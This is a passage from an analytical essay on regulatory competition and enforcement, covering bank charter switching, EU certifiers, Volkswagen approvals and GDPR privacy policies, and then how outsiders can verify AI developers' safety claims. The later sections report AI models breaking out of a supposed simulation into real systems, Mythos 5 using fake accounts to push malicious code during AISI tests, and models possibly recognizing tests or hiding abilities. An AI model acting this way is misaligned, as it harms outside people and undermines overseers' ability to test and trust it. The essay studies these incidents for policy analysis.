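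Rezende then accounted for differences in the banks' finances. A typical national bank's chance of a rating of 3 or worse fell from 12% to 5% if it switched to a state charter. For a typical state bank that switched to a national charter, the chance fell from 13% to 4%.

Ratings improved for banks that switched in either direction. If state supervisors were simply more lenient than the OCC, banks that left them should have received worse ratings. Each authority may be lenient with newcomers, or each bank may move to whichever authority views its particular business more favorably. Only the first explanation would suggest that regulators compete for banks.

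A third possibility is that healthy banks find it easier to switch, because authorities are supposed to turn away troubled applicants. To account for this, Rezende used the fees that the OCC and the states would charge a bank of a given size. These fees jump or change slope at certain sizes, which pushes some banks towards switching for reasons unrelated to their health. With this method, switching cut the estimated chance of a bad rating almost to zero. That effect seems too large to take literally, and Rezende concluded that most of the increase over the simpler estimates came from the form of the statistical model, not from the fees.

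Bank failures provide a separate check on whether regulators rate newcomers generously. If they do, recent arrivals should be in worse shape than long-standing banks with the same rating. Among banks rated 1 at the end of 2006, those that had switched regulators in the previous four years were about three times as likely to fail by 2012. Among banks rated 2, switchers were about 50% more likely to fail. In a broader comparison of banks with the same ratings and similar finances, switchers were 173% more likely to fail in a given year, which would raise the usual chance from 0.27% to 0.74%. Rezende concludes that switchers were riskier than their ratings implied, but does not claim that switching caused the failures.

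Some of these banks were probably escaping a downgrade. Colonial Bank left the OCC for a state charter in 2008, when the OCC was preparing to lower its rating, and failed the next year. Silverton Bank benefited from a delayed examination. It took a national charter in August 2007 with a rating of 2, although the OCC's examiners had already found "significant weaknesses". The OCC did not examine it fully until June 2008, 17 months after its last full examination, although the limit was 12. The OCC then lowered the rating straight to 5, and the bank failed in 2009. An OCC official said the agency had not known about measures previous regulators had taken at a third bank, Vineyard. A weak bank can gain from a switch even if the new regulator does not intend to be lenient, because the new regulator needs time to learn what the old one knew.

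### The case for letting banks choose

Rosen (2003), in *Is Three a Crowd?*, found evidence that competition between bank regulators can help. The regulators seem to specialize, so a bank changing its strategy can move to one that suits the new business. Some examiners also want what Rosen calls a "quiet life" and discourage changes that would make a bank harder to examine. A bank with only one possible regulator could not switch to avoid them.

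Rosen's 2005 study compared banks' profits before and after they switched regulators, excluding switches that followed mergers. From the year before a switch to five years after, return on assets rose by 0.09 percentage points, nearly a tenth of its earlier average. The ratio of capital to assets fell by about 5%, which made the banks somewhat more fragile. Rosen concluded that the risk of failure did not rise overall and that the evidence fitted beneficial competition between regulators better than a race to the bottom.

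Rezende, however, notes that Rosen found more failures among banks that switched after 1991, without blaming the switch for them. The gain in profits also appears only after 1991. The years from 1992 to 2003 were mostly calm for American banks, and in calm years a bank can earn more by taking risks that rarely go wrong. Rezende's data also cover the crisis that followed. Banks that switched may well have earned more in good years and failed more often in bad ones. If so, higher profits are weak evidence that switching was good for the public.

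### The Office of Thrift Supervision

Until 2011, American banks could also choose the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) as their regulator by taking a federal charter as a savings institution, or thrift, which mainly makes home loans. The OTS was also funded by fees, and its largest thrift, Washington Mutual, supplied 12 to 15% of its budget.

*Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (Levin, 2010) describes a Senate investigation's findings about Washington Mutual and its regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). OTS examiners reported poor lending at the bank every year from 2004, and each time the bank promised to do better. The agency took no enforcement action until 2008, the year the bank failed. In a 2007 email, the OTS's director called the bank's chief executive "my largest constituent". In October 2006, federal regulators jointly told banks to tighten their standards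 for risky mortgages, but the OTS gave its thrifts extra time. Washington Mutual had calculated that complying would cut its lending by 33%.

The FDIC, whose insurance fund would have to pay Washington Mutual's depositors if the bank failed, wanted stricter treatment of the bank. In 2006 the OTS stopped FDIC staff from joining its examinations of well-rated thrifts, and it later refused an FDIC examiner access to Washington Mutual's data and loan files. A strict regulator can make up for a lenient one only if it can examine the firm. According to The Regulatory Review's *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision* (2011), Senate investigators accused the OTS in their final report of having long promoted the interests of the institutions it supervised.

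Countrywide, the country's largest mortgage lender, came under OTS supervision on 12 March 2007, when its national bank became a thrift. The company said it wanted a single primary regulator, since the OTS would oversee both the bank and its parent (National Mortgage News, *Countrywide Plans Thrift Conversion*). Countrywide's chairman, Angelo Mozilo, said the change matched supervision to the company's focus on property lending (National Mortgage News, *Countrywide Thrift Conversion OK'd*). McCoy (2009), in *Prepared Statement of Patricia A. McCoy*, told a Senate committee that the OTS had reportedly promised Countrywide to be "less antagonistic". Both accounts could be true. But the OTS can hardly have caused most of Countrywide's bad loans, because Countrywide had built up its subprime business under other regulators and the market for subprime mortgages froze within months of the move.

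The clearest sign of a race to the bottom in McCoy's account comes from earlier rules. In 1996 the OTS declared that federal thrifts no longer had to obey state lending laws. As more states passed laws against abusive loans, national banks lobbied the OCC for the same exemption, and the OCC granted it in 2004. McCoy argues that the OCC feared they would otherwise switch to the thrift charter. After a rival regulator relaxed the rules, the OCC thus did the same for banks that had never switched. Its motive is harder to establish, because it could also have believed that national banks needed one set of rules nationwide.

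The Cato Institute's *Don't Blame Competition Between Regulators* objects that the crisis also struck countries where banks couldn't choose their regulator. Britain had a single bank supervisor, and Northern Rock collapsed anyway. This is a good argument that competition between regulators wasn't the main cause of the crisis, but it doesn't show whether American supervision would have been stricter without that competition.

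Congress abolished the OTS in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and other federal regulators took over its work in July 2011. The act also made it harder for troubled banks to switch regulators. In 2009 the FFIEC, a council of the federal bank regulators, had declared that conversions must not undermine supervisory actions. The Federal Reserve's *Interagency Statement on Restrictions on Conversions of Troubled Banks* (2012) explains how regulators apply the stricter rule in the act. A bank under a formal enforcement order generally cannot convert unless its new regulator presents a plan for fixing the problem and the old one does not object.

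Banks still switch regulators. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, most of those that did so in the decade after the financial crisis were small banks that gave up national charters for state ones. They liked having a regulator who was nearby and easy to reach by phone. They seem to have been choosing service over leniency, though a bank seeking leniency might give the same reason.

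### When the European Central Bank took over

European governments moved many banks to a new supervisor without asking them. In November 2014 the European Central Bank (ECB) took over direct supervision of about 130 large banks in the euro area, generally those with assets above €30 billion. National authorities continued to supervise the smaller ones, and the rules stayed the same for both groups.

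Haselmann, Singla and Vig (2022), in *Supranational Supervision*, used Germany's loan register to study the effect of moving banks to ECB supervision. They studied 43 German banks that calculate risk with their own models, and 29 of these banks moved to the ECB. The models give each loan a risk weight, which determines how much capital the bank must hold against it. Supervisors approve the models and can insist on more cautious ones. Because many companies borrow from several banks, the researchers could compare how banks under different supervisors rated the same borrower at the same time.

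Before the ECB took over their supervision, the larger banks reported risk weights 8.2 percentage points lower than the smaller banks did for the same companies, even though the larger banks lost more on these loans. Afterward, the larger banks' risk weights rose by about 7 points relative to the smaller banks', and the bias disappeared. Losses on the loans did not change, so the loans had not become riskier. Among ECB-supervised banks of similar size, those with fewer local officials on their supervisory teams also reported higher risk weights.

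German supervisors had apparently favoured large banks, but they had not favoured weak ones, since banks with high and low losses reported similar risk weights for the same borrower. American state examiners, by contrast, were most lenient when their local economy was in trouble. The German case also qualifies the concern that a central regulator will be lenient with the largest firms, because the national authorities were more lenient with them than the central regulator was.

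The ECB's strictness had drawbacks. For safer loans, the large banks' models became worse at distinguishing borrowers who would default from those who would not. The spread of estimated default probabilities also shrank by 6% relative to banks under local supervision. Haselmann and colleagues infer that the ECB knew less about the banks than local supervisors did. State bank supervisors in the United States made much the same argument when they defended their examiners' judgment.

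Risky business also moved to locally supervised banks, without any bank having to change its regulator. Banks under the ECB cut their lending to the same company by about 10% more than locally supervised banks did, and they cut most for the riskiest borrowers. Locally supervised banks ended up with almost all of the risky corporate bonds in the sample. Smaller banks are easier to close when they fail, but they often manage risk less well, so the effect on the financial system is unclear. Companies that had relied on ECB-supervised banks lost sales and employed fewer people. The banks themselves may have gained. Raunig and Sigmund, in *Restoring Confidence in Systemically Important Banks*, found that ECB supervision raised banks' returns, and they believe it did so mainly by restoring confidence in the banks.

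The EU's AI Act similarly divides enforcement between the AI Office and national authorities. A developer that found a risky use too troublesome to offer under its own name could license the model to a start-up, which would usually answer to a national authority. The banking evidence makes this plausible, but nobody has looked for it in AI.

### Certifiers that manufacturers hire

EU law requires an outside check before sale for many riskier products, such as lifts and breast implants. Notified bodies, which are mostly private companies authorized by a member state, carry out these checks. A manufacturer can pay any notified body in the EU with the right authorization to check its product, and if the product passes, can sell it in every member state. Notified bodies therefore have the same reason as a fee-funded bank regulator to keep their clients happy.

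Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland certified its quality controls from 1997. For years PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind. TÜV Rheinland announced each of its eight visits to the factory over about a decade, which gave PIP time to hide the industrial silicone. French health inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures.

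The US Food and Drug Administration had inspected the same factory in 2000 because PIP was selling saline-filled implants in America. The agency then warned PIP of at least eleven breaches of manufacturing standards. The comparison is inexact because the FDA was examining a different product under different rules, but it suggests that a determined inspector could find problems there.

There is no good evidence that PIP chose TÜV Rheinland because it was lenient. The certifier did roughly what the law required. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to test implants, examine business records or make unannounced visits unless it had evidence that something might be wrong. A French appeal court nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. A manufacturer doesn't need to look for a lenient certifier if every certifier can meet its obligations without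 inspecting the manufacturer's storeroom.

Other evidence suggests that a manufacturer could have found a lenient notified body. In 2012 reporters from the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and *The Daily Telegraph* posed as the makers of an invented hip implant modelled on designs with known safety problems. They approached notified bodies in several countries, and some were willing to help get the implant onto the market.

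The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, changed several of these conditions:

- Notified bodies must visit each manufacturer of higher-risk devices unannounced at least once every five years.
- Experts from the Commission and other member states help to assess a notified body before its own government authorizes it.
- A manufacturer cannot apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, and it must disclose earlier applications that it withdrew or that another body refused.

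The last of these works like the American limits on troubled banks, because the next certifier learns about the earlier refusal. Manufacturers still choose and pay their certifiers. The tougher assessment also left fewer certifiers, with only about 20 notified bodies qualified when the regulation took effect, compared with around 80 a decade earlier. Manufacturers waited so long for certificates that in 2023 the EU postponed the deadlines for older devices to 2027 and 2028.

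### Car approval and Volkswagen

A carmaker needs a public authority's approval for each type of car. Under the rules in force until 2020, it could apply in any EU country and hire a laboratory to run the tests, and one approval let it sell the car throughout the EU. Only the authority that had granted an approval could withdraw it.

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that detected laboratory tests and cut emissions only during them. The company admitted that about 11 million diesel cars worldwide had the software, about 8.5 million of them in Europe. American researchers had exposed the problem by measuring emissions on the road. The European Commission's own scientists had published road measurements in 2011 showing that diesel cars emitted far more than in the laboratory, but no national approval authority had looked for such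 software.

The approval authorities did little even after the scandal broke. In December 2016 the Commission opened legal proceedings against Germany, Luxembourg, Spain and the United Kingdom for failing to penalize the Volkswagen group, whose cars they had approved. By then Volkswagen had agreed to pay up to $14.7 billion in the United States over about 475,000 cars. Most of this went to buying back cars and compensating owners, so it isn't comparable to a fine. In Germany, public prosecutors rather than the approval authority imposed the first large penalty, €1 billion in 2018.

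Carmakers could choose which country's authority approved their models. Luxembourg, which has no large car factory, approved some Audis. But in the Volkswagen and Fiat cases, the lenient authority was in the carmaker's home country. Germany's authority had approved many of the affected Volkswagens, so the company seems to have had little need to look abroad. In 2016 German officials concluded that some Fiat models reduced their emission controls after about 22 minutes, just longer than the official test. Italy, which had approved the cars, rejected the finding, and Germany could not withdraw an Italian approval.

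Regulation 2018/858, which has applied since September 2020, still lets carmakers choose their approval authority, but they can no longer count on a lenient authority's decisions being final. Every member state must now check cars already on sale, at a rate of at least one for every 40,000 newly registered the year before. The Commission can test cars itself, order recalls across the EU, and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car, or €3 billion for 100,000 cars, if no member state has already punished it for the same violation. The Commission also reviews the approval authorities' work.

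### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Unlike these cases, an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows what happens when firms cannot choose their inspectors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Gujarat required many factories to have private auditors measure their pollution, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

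The researchers changed the arrangement for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. The regulator assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a common fund. Technicians revisited some of the factories to repeat the measurements. In the second year, the auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke. The technicians' measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Incompetent auditors would have made errors in both directions, without that cluster, so most of the false readings were probably deliberate.

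Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Auditors who worked under both arrangements reported more honestly when the factory hadn't hired them. The factories then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

Random assignment makes this experiment the strongest evidence that an inspector's incentives can affect actual harm. But the researchers changed how auditors were chosen, who paid them and how their work was checked all at once, so the experiment can't show whether any one of these changes would have been enough. The factories also had reason to fear honest reports, because the regulator could fine them or shut them down.

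### When choosing a regulator weakens safety

Letting a firm choose its regulator or certifier seems most dangerous when that body needs the firm's fees and the people at risk cannot judge the product. Washington Mutual's regulator and Gujarat's auditors depended on fees from the firms they checked, and patients could not test the silicone in their implants. Germany's car authority, however, had little to gain financially from Volkswagen, and an authority that wants to protect a national champion can be lenient without needing its fees or competing for its business.

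Letting firms choose their regulator does less harm when a second authority can check the result and act on it, as the Commission now can with cars, and when the next regulator receives the firm's record. Choice can be useful when regulators differ in expertise or speed. A small bank that switches to get faster responses poses little risk if the new examiner reads the old one's file. Removing the choice does not solve the problem by itself. Northern Rock failed even though it had only one possible supervisor, and the ECB's stricter supervision pushed some risky lending towards banks it did not supervise.

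Frontier developers have much more influence over the outside specialists who test their models before release than over the AI Office, which does not depend on their fees. A developer usually picks these testers and decides how much access they get and for how long. This puts the developer in much the same position as a factory in Gujarat before the experiment, although some testers refuse payment from the developers they evaluate. Even a tester that takes no money may hesitate to publish harsh findings if it needs the developer's permission to test the next model.

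## Spending on what inspectors can verify

Even an inspector independent of the firm can check only part of what the law requires. The GDPR requires companies to tell people in plain language what they do with personal data. A regulator can easily see whether a privacy policy leaves out a required item, but whether the language is plain enough is a matter of opinion. Similarly, the AI Act requires developers of the riskiest models to document their evaluations and reduce the risks they find, and only the documentation is easy to check. If a company expects a regulator to check one duty and not another, enforcement will influence what it spends money on as well as how much it spends.

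### Measured and unmeasured work

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed this problem in a 1991 article, *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. In their model an employee divides attention between several tasks, and the employer can measure the results of only some. A teacher, for example, can prepare pupils for a test or encourage their curiosity. A bonus for test scores gives the teacher a reason to shift time towards test preparation, although the school wants both.

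In the simplest version, the tasks are equally tiring, so the employee cares only about the total amount of work, not how it is divided. An employee who earns a₁ per unit of work on one task and a₂ on the other will do both only if a₁ = a₂. The school cannot measure curiosity, so a₂ is zero, and any bonus for test scores draws all the teacher's effort away from encouraging curiosity. If the school needs some of both, it does best to pay a flat salary and rely on the teacher's own interest in the job.

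Fines affect companies in much the same way. In the basic deterrence model, a company with several duties spends first where each dollar most reduces its expected penalties. Suppose, with invented numbers, that spending an extra $1 million on documentation lowers a developer's expected fines by $3 million, because missing documents are easy to spot, and that spending the same amount on research into alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the goals its developer intended, lowers them by $100,000. Fines then give the developer a reason to pay for the documentation but not the research.

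Unlike a teacher, a company can hire more people, so stricter checks on documents won't reduce alignment research if lawyers write the documents. They might if both jobs need the same researchers, computing power or few weeks before a launch. Holmström and Milgrom suggested putting measurable and unmeasurable tasks in different jobs for this reason. The two kinds of work can also support each other, since a developer that must publish test results has to run the tests first.

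### An inspection game with two duties

*Regulatory Compliance with Limited Enforceability* (Ganglmair, Krämer and Gambato, 2024) models this problem as a game between a regulator and a firm that writes a privacy policy. The policy must disclose certain details about how the firm uses data, and it must be readable. The firm can meet both duties, one or neither, and each costs the same amount, k. The regulator decides which duties to check without knowing what the firm has chosen.

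The regulator detects missing disclosures with probability π_d and poor readability with probability π_r. Both probabilities exceed one half, but π_d is higher because disclosure is more objective. The regulator never accuses a firm that complied. If it catches a violation of either duty, the firm loses the entire value of the policy, v. Meeting both duties costs less than v, so the firm can always afford to comply. The regulator can check both duties if it is well funded but only one if it is poorly funded.

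Suppose the policy is worth 100, each duty costs 30, and the detection rates are 90% for disclosure and 60% for readability. The table shows what the firm keeps on average.

| The firm's choice | Regulator checks both duties | Regulator can check only one |
|---|---|---|
| Meet both | 40 | 40 |
| Disclosure only | 28 | 44.8 |
| Readability only | 7 | 44.8 |
| Neither | 4 | 28 |

A firm facing the well-funded regulator meets both duties, but a firm facing the poorly funded regulator does better by meeting only one duty and hoping that the regulator checks it.

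The poorly funded regulator has to be unpredictable. If it always checked the same duty, whether disclosure or readability, every firm would meet that duty and ignore the other. With these numbers, it checks readability 60% of the time and disclosure 40%, while 60% of firms meet only the disclosure duty and 40% only the readability duty. The regulator checks readability more often, even though it is harder to check, because more firms neglect it. A real authority might be tempted to do the opposite, since checking disclosure is more reliable.

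Ganglmair and colleagues drew three predictions from the game:

1. **Stricter rules increase disclosure more than readability.** A firm that meets only one duty is more likely to choose the one whose violation the regulator would probably detect.
2. **Firms that expect more scrutiny write more readable policies.** Most firms already disclose what they must, so extra scrutiny mainly affects the duty they had neglected.
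3. **Better-funded regulators get more readable policies, with a smaller effect on disclosure.** A regulator that can check both duties removes the chance that a violation will escape because the regulator was looking at something else.

The last prediction does not hold for every firm. If each duty costs 40 instead of 30, a firm facing the well-funded regulator keeps 24 by meeting only the disclosure duty and 20 by meeting both, so it ignores readability. Under the poorly funded regulator, 40% of such firms would have written readable policies, so more money for the regulator produces more disclosure but less readability in this case. The prediction therefore holds only if most firms can write readable policies fairly cheaply.

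### Privacy policies in sixteen German states

Researchers can test these predictions in Germany, where state data protection authorities enforce the GDPR with different budgets. A company answers to the authority in the state where it has its headquarters. In 2018 the authorities' budgets ranged from roughly €5 to €44 per firm in their state.

Ganglmair and colleagues used the Internet Archive to collect 585,329 privacy policies that 75,683 German firms had posted between 2014 and mid-2021. Each firm had at least one policy from before the GDPR became enforceable in May 2018 and one from after. They measured disclosure by the number of topics in each policy and by a word count that gave extra weight to passages on topics the GDPR requires.

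The researchers measured readability with two formulas. The German version of the Flesch score starts at 180, then subtracts the average words per sentence and 58.5 times the average syllables per word. A higher score means an easier text. American states use the English version to regulate insurance contracts. The other formula is a Swedish index based on sentence length and the share of very long words. They chose it because it best matched people's judgments in about 4,000 comparisons of short passages.

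*Effective Regulation and Firm Compliance* (Gambato, Ganglmair and Krämer, 2026) reports that after the GDPR became enforceable, the number of topics in privacy policies rose by about 50% and the weighted word count by almost 80%. These figures treat changes in logarithms as percentages, and the exact increases are about 63% and 118%. Readability hardly changed. The Flesch score fell by about 4%, which means the policies became harder to read, while the Swedish index improved by 0.4%. The choice of formula doesn't explain the poor result, since readability worsened on 22 of the 33 formulas tested and improved on only seven.

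By one estimate, if German regulators adopted American standards for insurance contracts, fewer than 30% of privacy policies would meet the equivalent of the Texas minimum, and only a few percent would meet the stricter standard in Michigan and Massachusetts. The German text of the GDPR would do far worse than the average privacy policy.

The large gap between disclosure and readability strongly supports the first prediction, but the gap might have another cause. The GDPR made firms explain more, including the legal basis for using data and people's right to have it erased, and such explanations tend to be hard to read. Policies written after the GDPR were harder to read towards the end of the document, where firms put more of the required details. Firms might therefore have written less readable policies even if regulators could measure readability perfectly.

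To separate these explanations, Ganglmair and colleagues compared firms that expected different amounts of scrutiny. They assumed that German regulators would focus on the same industries as Britain's data protection authority had before the GDPR. The Flesch readability score fell by 4.5% in industries with no British cases, 4.8% in those with a medium number of cases per firm, and 3.2% in those with the most, so the decline did not shrink steadily as expected scrutiny rose.

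The evidence on budgets is also weak. Larger budgets were not associated with significantly more disclosure, which is what the model predicts. Each extra euro per firm was associated with a slightly smaller fall in the Flesch score, by about 0.02 percentage points. At that rate, the budget difference between the poorest and the richest authority would offset less than one point of the 4% decline. The Flesch result is significant only at the 10% level, and there was no significant effect on the Swedish index.

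Before the GDPR, policies had become less readable where an authority's budget grew faster. That link weakened after the GDPR but did not disappear. A weaker negative relationship is less direct evidence of effective enforcement than the study's summary suggests. The ranking of states also does not obviously follow their budgets. Gambato and colleagues report that readability fell most in Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania and least in Rhineland-Palatinate, although authorities in the northeast generally have more money than those in the southwest.

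Readability formulas are only a proxy for whether people understand a text. A policy full of short, meaningless sentences would score well. A clear policy also doesn't guarantee that the company handles data carefully, so the study measures how firms describe their conduct, not the conduct itself.

Most of the firms were also small. About 62% had fewer than ten employees and only 2% had more than 250. The large firms improved their readability more than the small ones, or at least let it decline less, perhaps because they had lawyers and faced larger fines. A frontier developer might therefore respond more to a well-funded regulator than the average German firm did.

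### Workplace inspections in California

Inspections can reduce actual harm when inspectors can see what causes it. California's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspections at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces inspected this way with 409 similar ones that the agency could have chosen but did not.

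Levine (2012) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs than the others. The researchers found no harm to sales, credit ratings, employment or wages. The agency chose the workplaces at random, so the inspected employers were probably no more careful than the others to begin with.

After an inspection, employers might have discouraged workers from reporting injuries. But they would probably find it easier to hide a sprained wrist than an amputation, so underreporting would lower the number of claims by more than their total cost. In California, costs fell more than the number of injuries did. This suggests that at least some of the improvement was real, and that inspections prevented some expensive accidents.

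The same researchers later studied a federal program that also assigned some inspections at random. The program targeted workplaces with two to four times the national injury rate, according to Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that received a report on the trial. Their 2023 article, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, found that an inspection reduced serious injuries by 9% over the next five years.

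A safety inspector can see that a saw has no guard, and the cheapest way to satisfy the inspector, installing one, also prevents injuries. The German firms, however, could satisfy a regulator by adding paragraphs that few people would read. Whether enforcement improves safety therefore depends largely on how closely what inspectors check is connected to the harm.

### Which AI duties an outsider can verify

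The table ranks six kinds of evidence that AI rules require, or might require, from easiest to hardest to verify. Applying the German and Californian findings to these duties is an inference, because nobody has measured whether AI developers spend more on the duties that regulators can check.

| Evidence | What an outsider can check | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Whether it exists and covers the required subjects | Whether the developer follows it |
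| Model report | Whether it describes the required tests | Whether the summary reflects all the evidence |
| Security controls | Whether a given control is in place and resists a test attack | Whether there are gaps that nobody thought to test |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Whether the model can perform a given task | Whether it could do more with better prompting or tools |
| Incident reports | Whether a reported incident happened as described | Whether the developer missed or withheld others |
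| Evidence about alignment | How the model behaved in particular tests | Why it behaved that way, and what it would do elsewhere |

A regulator can check a framework without visiting the developer. But because California can sue a developer for breaking the promises in its framework, the developer has a reason to promise less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports an accusation of this kind by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, who wrote that Anthropic was the first company to supplement its main safety policy with a weaker "frontier compliance framework", which has no binding rules on how the company uses models internally. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company needed the flexibility. Both explanations could be true, but separating legal promises from a wider safety policy is what the multitask model would predict.

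Model reports are harder to verify because a developer decides how to summarize its evidence. In August 2026 Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that a private version was less certain, giving a central estimate just below two and calling a higher figure plausible. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, read the private version and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. A regulator that saw only the public report could have confirmed that Anthropic had addressed the subject, but not how close it was to the threshold of two.

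Outside reviewers can also find ordinary mistakes if they see the underlying data. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, which argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR agreed with that conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate. Part of the evidence was a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

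Security controls are the closest equivalent to a guard on a saw, because an inspector can try to get past them. Developers can overlook simple failures in these controls. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organizations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. An inspector could have found that error by trying to open a web page from inside the test. Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in a filter connected with chemical and biological weapons, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on its latest risk report. These failures show why a regulator needs to test the controls instead of reading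 a description of them.

An outsider can test a model's dangerous capabilities with little more than the ability to send it requests. Completing a task proves that the model can do it, but a model that fails might still succeed with better instructions or tools, or might be hiding its ability. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5, METR (2026) gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR had too few difficult tasks to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. A regulator could therefore prove that a developer had underestimated a model more easily than it could rule this out.

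The main difficulty with incident reports is finding the incidents that nobody reported. Anthropic identified three of its four break-ins by searching about 141,000 records of tests. The search missed some records, and the company found the fourth incident, which had happened in January, while gathering material for METR in August 2026. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other incident as serious. The developer missed an incident in its own records while looking for one, so a regulator that waits for reports should expect to miss more.

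### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Alignment is the hardest of these to verify, even for specialists. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic (2026) judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models to be low. It based this judgment on how capable the models are, how it trained them, how they behaved in tests and how well it monitors them. It acknowledged that the models might be hiding abilities and might recognize tests more often than it believed.

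In October, METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as fairly lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither.

Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples the company had left out of the public version.

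If the risk is low because models are not yet capable of catastrophic harm, a developer that spent nothing on alignment could get the same favourable conclusion. A regulator that judged developers only by their current level of risk would therefore give them little reason to fund alignment research until their models became more dangerous.

Better access solves only part of the problem. METR had much more access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Much of the evidence still had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure what it meant. The published version also omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, which Anthropic removed to avoid helping competitors. As a result, other experts cannot fully check METR's conclusions.

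Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk of verifying developers' claims about losing control of AI, because the claims are too vague to prove or disprove. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Developers report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training made a model safer or just taught it to pass. Similarly, a privacy lawyer could raise a policy's Flesch score by cutting long sentences in half without making the policy any clearer.

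A dispute over Anthropic's AI models shows how hard it can be to verify whether safety spending worked. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 attempts, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case it used fake accounts to press a software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to better training or to the models realizing they were being tested. Anthropic's spending made the models safer if training was the reason, but it may have bought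 little more than a better test result if the models recognized the test.

A regulator would need to settle such a question before it could fine a developer for poor alignment work, and a court might demand stronger proof than a researcher would. The German model assumes that a regulator detects more than half of the violations it looks for. If the detection rate for the harder duty were 5%, then even if the regulator checked everything, a firm would meet that duty only if doing so cost less than about 5% of the value at stake. At the earlier detection rate of 60%, that limit was 37.5%.

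Differences between AI regulators may therefore have little effect on published frameworks, which even a small office can check, or on alignment research, which no regulator can yet judge reliably. These differences probably matter most for security controls, capability tests and the search for unreported incidents. Only regulators with skilled staff and access to a developer's systems can check much of this work, and others have to rely on what the developer writes.

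## First enforcement cases and what other firms learn from them

A developer deciding how much to spend on security or capability tests has to guess how often a regulator will check them. It can base that guess partly on how the regulator has treated other firms. AI regulators have brought so few cases that a single one could change what every developer expects, whereas one more case changes little in an industry that has already had thousands.

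A test case shows what a law means and whether the regulator will act. If the case goes to appeal, it also shows whether the courts will uphold the penalty, which matters because a company whose fine is cancelled pays little more than its lawyers' fees.

Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula from probability theory, shows why early cases carry so much weight. If courts have upheld u of the n fines they have reviewed, the formula puts the chance that they will uphold the next one at

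(u + 1) / (n + 2)

The table applies the formula to the strict regulator in the earlier invented example, which punishes 20% of violations with a $1.5 billion fine.

| Record in court | Chance that the next fine stands | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No cases yet | 50% | $150 million |
| One fine upheld | 67% | $200 million |
| One fine annulled | 33% | $100 million |
| Ten upheld, ten annulled | 50% | $150 million |
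| Ten upheld, eleven annulled | 48% | $143 million |

The developer would buy a $120 million safeguard before any case reached court, but not after the regulator lost its first case. A regulator with twenty decided cases could lose another without changing the developer's decision. The formula treats all cases as equally informative, but a real company's lawyers would learn more from a judgment about conduct like the company's than from one about a procedural mistake.

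### Publicity about workplace violations

The best measurement of general deterrence comes from *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020), which studied press releases from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US federal workplace safety agency. OSHA and its state counterparts inspect fewer than 1% of workplaces a year, so most employers know about enforcement only from what happens to others.

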